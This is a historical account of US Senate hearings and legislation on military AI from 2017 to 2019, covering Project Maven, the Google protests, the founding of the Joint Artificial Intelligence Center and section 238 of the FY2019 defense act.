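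In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Testimony from Outside Experts on Recommendations for a Future National Defense Strategy* (2017), the witnesses disagreed about AI. Mara Karlin of Johns Hopkins University wanted the armed forces to exploit it, in keeping with "the American way of war". Thomas Spoehr, a retired Army general at the Heritage Foundation, hoped not to find AI, robots or swarms of small drones among the keys to future success. He said they had become fashionable in Washington but would give only a temporary advantage. Work had accepted much the same point about the Third Offset, but Spoehr preferred to rely on America's alliances and the services' ability to fight together.

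David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation had better evidence for his doubts. In RAND's war games against China and Russia, American forces repeatedly lacked what they needed to win. He thought they could close the gap with better-protected bases and communications and with weapons that were already for sale or nearly finished, such as long-range antiship missiles. He put the extra cost at $20 billion to $30 billion a year and said that "highly exotic things like artificial intelligence and robots" were not the answer. His argument concerned the next few years and did not rule out AI for later, but it suggested that Maven, which helped analysts watch ISIS, would not do much for the wars that worried the committee most.

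McCain asked each witness about the missile North Korea had just tested, which he believed could reach the United States. He did not pursue the disagreement in his questions. Reed used his turn to estimate that rebuilding the armed forces would cost about $1 trillion over ten years. Within days, Maven's first algorithms were in use against ISIS.

### Google's employees and the case for Maven

Google was one of the companies working on Maven. In 2018 employees protested the contract, and some resigned. Cassano reported that many argued people, not computers, should classify drone images, because the results could help determine whom a drone killed. Others did not want Google to work for DoD at all. The company announced that it would not renew the contract, which left DoD looking for another partner.

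Supporters of the project argued that it would spare analysts tedious work that often did not get done. Theodore Johnson, a retired Navy commander, told Cassano there were "not enough eyes" to watch every minute of video. He also argued that DoD had fallen behind the private sector and had no choice but to buy AI from it. Cukor had said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon" and would assist a human operator. Allen thought the stakes were fairly low as long as the software only counted cars.

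But Allen conceded that analysts can also use drone video to decide whether someone is taking part in the fighting, and may therefore be a lawful target. The Congressional Research Service wrote more bluntly that Maven was meant to "automatically identify hostile activity for targeting". The employees were right that their work could contribute to a strike, even though a person would still make the decision. The value of that person's judgment depended partly on how often the software was wrong, and neither Cukor nor Allen had given an error rate. Directive 3000.09 offered little help because it covers how weapons select and attack targets, and has little on software that directs people's attention.

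Despite the dispute, the FY2019 act, which President Trump signed in August 2018, included all the money DoD had requested for Maven. In March 2019 Shanahan, by then the director of the JAIC, told the Emerging Threats subcommittee what DoD had gained from the project. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) wrote that Maven had produced data, tools and model contracts for later projects, and that DoD was already reusing some of the tools in its response to wildfires and hurricanes.

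The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took over most of Maven in 2023. By 2025 the name also covered the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders manage targets. NATO bought a version that year.

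## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the 2018 defense bill

On April 18, 2018, about a month before SASC marked up its defense bill for fiscal year 2019, the Emerging Threats subcommittee asked Michael Griffin how DoD could get new technology to its forces faster. Griffin had been Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for two months. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, now chaired the subcommittee, and Heinrich was the ranking member.

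In the hearing transcript *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2020), Ernst worried about the "valley of death" between the laboratories that develop technology and the offices that buy it. Griffin mostly blamed a culture that punished program managers whenever a test failed. He was most specific about lasers and gave a timetable for them, but not for AI. With steady funding, he thought DoD could have a laser for an Army vehicle in a few years, a 300-kilowatt one in five or six, and a megawatt weapon in space in ten.

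Peters introduced the subject by talking about self-driving cars, an important industry in Michigan. People had told him that once AI could drive safely through Washington or New York, it would be ready for every other industry, and he thought the same would be true of war. He had seen reports that DoD and the intelligence agencies were planning a joint AI center. He was also working on language for the NDAA that would give DoD more flexibility to use commercial AI. He asked whether the reports were true and how the committee could help.

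Griffin confirmed the plan and said Secretary Mattis had committed to it in testimony, probably the week before. Griffin's staff were working out who should lead the center, where it should be and which projects it should take on. He had been told that 592 DoD projects had AI "as some piece of them", from basic research to nearly field-ready equipment. Only some of these belonged in the center. DoD was due to give Congress an AI strategy in about two months, and the center would be part of it.

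When Peters asked again whether Congress should do anything, Griffin said no, because DoD already had the authority it needed. Peters suggested that being first in AI might be "everything". Griffin agreed that AI was critical but did not want to become too occupied with "the new shiny object". He preferred to start with driverless supply trucks. By his figures, 52 percent of casualties in war zones had occurred during deliveries of things like food and fuel, and the trucks would not have to deal with pedestrians and road signs there.

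Heinrich had asked earlier about Griffin's own powers. Griffin had told a House committee the day before that they were mainly advisory, and he now explained that his office could not direct funding or programs. He did not want to run the services' programs from the Pentagon, but he wanted the power a company vice president has to order a change of course while leaving a program's manager in charge.

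This was hard to reconcile with what he told Peters. If the center was to bring order to hundreds of projects, most of them run by other people, someone would need the power that Griffin said he lacked. No senator pointed this out. Afterwards, members sent Griffin 25 written questions on subjects ranging from lasers to cold-climate research, but none about the AI center.

### A center under the Chief Information Officer

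On June 27, 2018, Patrick Shanahan, who had succeeded Work as deputy secretary, ordered the creation of the JAIC. (He was not related to Jack Shanahan, the director of Project Maven.) The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had already called for a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for AI in October 2016, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Work welcomed the center but wished it had not taken so long.

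The memo gave the JAIC four tasks, according to a summary for defense contractors by the law firm Covington (2018). The center was to run large projects, called National Mission Initiatives, on urgent problems that the armed services had in common. It was to build up shared data, tools and expertise, so that new teams would not have to start from nothing as Maven's had. It was also to work with industry and other partners, and to help write standards for developing and delivering AI. The memo gave DoD's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, 30 days to list the first initiatives, which were to begin within the following 90 days. Maven would move to the JAIC.

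Patrick Shanahan put the JAIC under Deasy, whose office was responsible for DoD's computers and networks, although Griffin's staff had been deciding who should lead the center ten weeks earlier. Griffin was to go on promoting new AI technology, but Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) noted that he had no clear role in the center.

One argument for choosing Deasy was that Maven had struggled to get data and computing power from DoD's existing systems. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organization, told Breaking Defense that DoD did not keep all the surveillance data it collected, or store it in formats that machine learning could easily use. But DARPA and DoD's Silicon Valley office both answered to Griffin, so the center would have to coordinate with much of DoD's AI research across an organizational boundary.

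The services and defense agencies had to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year, a threshold DoD was to review annually. They kept full control of smaller projects, which would have included one the size of Google's first Maven contract, worth $9 million. Even on larger projects, they did not have to follow the JAIC's direction, and the JAIC could not cancel a service's project or take its money.

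DoD expected the center to cost about $1.7 billion over six years, according to a request to Congress that Futurism reported. Work called the initial funding "quite modest". DoD had to find the money late in the budget cycle. To use fiscal year 2018 funds, it would probably need Congress to approve a transfer from other programs. For 2019, Congress would have to amend or add to appropriations bills it was already considering. Congress had not voted to create the JAIC, but it could decide through funding how fast the center grew.

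The dispute over Google had influenced the memo. In the first paragraph, Patrick Shanahan called for "boldness and alacrity" in using AI and a strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety. At a July 11 meeting about the center, the Defense Innovation Board agreed to help DoD develop principles for using AI.

DoD sent Congress a classified AI strategy in June, about when Griffin had promised it. The public did not get a summary until February 2019, as FedScoop (2019) reported, and much of its content was already known by then.

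### From section 226 to section 238

Three weeks before the memo, SASC had proposed a different arrangement. Section 226 of its bill, S. 2987, covered "joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition activities". The committee's report on the bill, *The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), states that the provision would require the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to focus and coordinate DoD's work on AI, and that this should include coordination among the services and a comprehensive strategy.

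The committee legislated even though Griffin had said there was no need, and it gave the job to him. The report does not name the provision's author. Peters had said in April that he was drafting something on AI for the bill, so he probably contributed, but this does not prove that he wrote section 226.

The report gave quantum science more prominence than AI. Its section on quantum science, which the committee also assigned to Griffin, had several paragraphs on technical challenges, secrecy and the need to work with industry. The committee recommended extra money for quantum research, including $5 million for the Army. In another section, it asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to compare American technology with that of rivals, and listed AI among the "longer-term" fields, although Maven's software had already been in use against ISIS for six months.

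The House took another approach. Its bill proposed a council to oversee DoD's policy on AI and machine learning. When negotiators from the two chambers combined the bills, they kept the Senate provision's title and made it section 238 of the final act. (In SASC's own bill, section 238 was about soldiers' exposure to blasts from heavy weapons, so the number alone can mislead anyone tracing the clause.)

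Section 238 told the secretary of defense to establish a set of activities to coordinate the development of AI and bring it into operational use. Within a year, the secretary had to name a senior official with the main responsibility for this work. That official's duties included:

- writing a detailed strategic plan for developing and adopting AI;
- using existing flexibility in hiring, purchasing and partnerships to speed up the work;
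- working with other officials on ethical, legal and other policies for AI in military operations;
- regularly bringing together officials from across DoD to oversee AI policy.

The last duty replaced the House's council. The negotiators also let the secretary choose the official, whereas SASC had named Griffin's post. By then, DoD had placed the JAIC under Deasy. If the Senate's version had become law, Griffin would have had the legal duty to coordinate AI, while Deasy oversaw the center set up to do it.

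The ethics provision assigned the job of making policy to the Defense Department, which wanted to use the technology. It set no limit on autonomous weapons and no rule for when a person must approve an attack, leaving both questions to the department.

The secretary also had a year to define AI for DoD. Until then the act supplied its own definition, which covered five kinds of system or technique. One kind was any artificial system that can either learn from experience and improve when given data, which fits Maven well, or perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. A ship's automatic missile defenses could arguably qualify on the second ground. Such a broad definition made it less likely that a program would be overlooked, but it was little help in counting AI projects or totaling their cost.

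Section 238 did not create or mention the JAIC, and President Trump signed the act almost seven weeks after Patrick Shanahan's memo. The law later influenced the center, however. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, wrote that DoD had used elements of section 238 to help define the center's roles. In December 2018, the center hired a team from RAND to help with the analysis.

### The AI commission and McCain's absence

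Section 1051 of the act also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House counterpart of Ernst's subcommittee, had introduced a House bill for such a commission in March 2018. Ernst followed in the Senate with S. 2806.

The leaders of six congressional committees, including SASC, chose 12 of the commission's 15 members, the secretary of defense chose two, and the secretary of commerce chose one. The commission's subject was wider than the JAIC's and included America's competitive position, foreign advances, education, ethics and the laws of war. It had to make recommendations to the president and Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became its chairman and Work its vice chairman.

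McCain had little visible part in this. He had been in Arizona since December 2017, undergoing treatment for brain cancer, and did not return to the Senate. Inhofe led the committee in his absence and reported the bill to the full Senate on June 5. The committee named the bill after McCain, who was still chairman. Trump signed it on August 13, and McCain died 12 days later.

McCain still had influence over the bill after he left Washington because his staff continued to work on it under Brose, but the senators who publicly took up AI that spring were Peters and Ernst. McCain's clearest contribution was indirect. His earlier reorganization of the Pentagon had led to the post that SASC wanted to put in charge of AI, though DoD then gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to someone else.

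### The subcommittee asks for results in March 2019

A House subcommittee was the first to question DoD about the new center. Deasy testified there in December about setting it up (*Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, 2018). Ernst's subcommittee held its own hearing on March 12, 2019, its first of the new Congress. Peters had become ranking member, and this time the hearing was entirely about AI. Heinrich announced that he was starting a Senate AI caucus that week with Ernst, Peters and three other senators.

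When Jack Shanahan testified, he had been the JAIC's director for just over two months. He had 30 people, expected more than 50 within five months, and would get no permanent positions until fiscal year 2020. In his testimony, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), he described the first two projects, one to predict when H-60 helicopters needed maintenance and the other to help with the response to wildfires and hurricanes. A project on computer security was due in 2020, and another, aimed at operations against rivals such as China and Russia, was still at an early stage.

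These were cautious choices for a center that DoD had justified by competition with China and Russia, but the helicopters already produced data, and the savings would be fairly easy to measure. Even so, Jack Shanahan told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that important maintenance records were often missing, wrong or not detailed enough. Lewis had warned of much the same problem with surveillance data when the center was founded.

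Almost nine months after the memo, Heinrich asked whether the services were coordinating their larger projects with the JAIC. Jack Shanahan replied, "It's not fully in place yet." He said 511 projects had AI as their primary focus in fiscal year 2018. The 592 projects in Griffin's earlier testimony also included those in which AI was only one part, so the lower figure does not mean that DoD had dropped projects. Jack Shanahan still wanted to find out what all the projects were for and how much they cost.

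He believed that section 238 would give him the authority he needed, but reserved the right to return in a year and "make a different case". According to his prepared statement, the JAIC would not control the services' projects or budgets. He hoped to attract the services with data, tools and money, and planned to spend about $30 million on six to ten of their projects in 2020. This was a realistic approach for someone who could not give orders, but services with enough money of their own could ignore him.

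Heinrich later asked in writing for a breakdown of the $927 million that DoD had requested for AI in fiscal year 2020. DARPA was to get $409 million, the JAIC $268 million and Maven $250 million. Maven still had its own budget, although under the memo it was supposed to move into the center. The $927 million did not cover all of DoD's AI programs. The acting secretary of defense had classified the total for all of them as secret, so the public could not check it, although senators could request it.

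The witnesses were more open about the technology's weaknesses. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, showed the senators two pictures of a panda that looked the same to a person. Someone had added a little digital noise to one of them, and a trained program identified that one as a gibbon with high certainty. In another example, a sticker on a stop sign made a program read it as a speed limit sign. Highnam said that such systems failed in unexpected ways and that nobody yet had a proper engineering discipline for building them.

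Peters asked what worried the witnesses most about the ethics of military AI. Jack Shanahan said that Maven's algorithms were "light years away" from fully autonomous weapons and that none had gone into use without rigorous testing, but he gave no test results. He pointed to DoD's existing policy on autonomy in weapons and to the principles the Defense Innovation Board was developing. Highnam was more concerned about biased training data and about using systems before anyone understood how they could fail. When Peters asked whether they were consulting philosophers and ethicists, Highnam mentioned a panel at a DARPA conference the week before.

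Hirono asked in writing who at DoD was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Jack Shanahan answered that the responsibility would be "widely shared across the Department", among developers, trainers, leaders and users, and that the JAIC would help write the policies. Sharing responsibility among so many people makes it hard for a senator to know whom to question when something goes wrong, though it is reasonable to expect everyone who builds or uses a system to behave ethically.

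In the FY2021 NDAA, Congress moved the JAIC from the Chief Information Officer to directly under the deputy secretary of defense. In 2022, DoD merged it with other data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.
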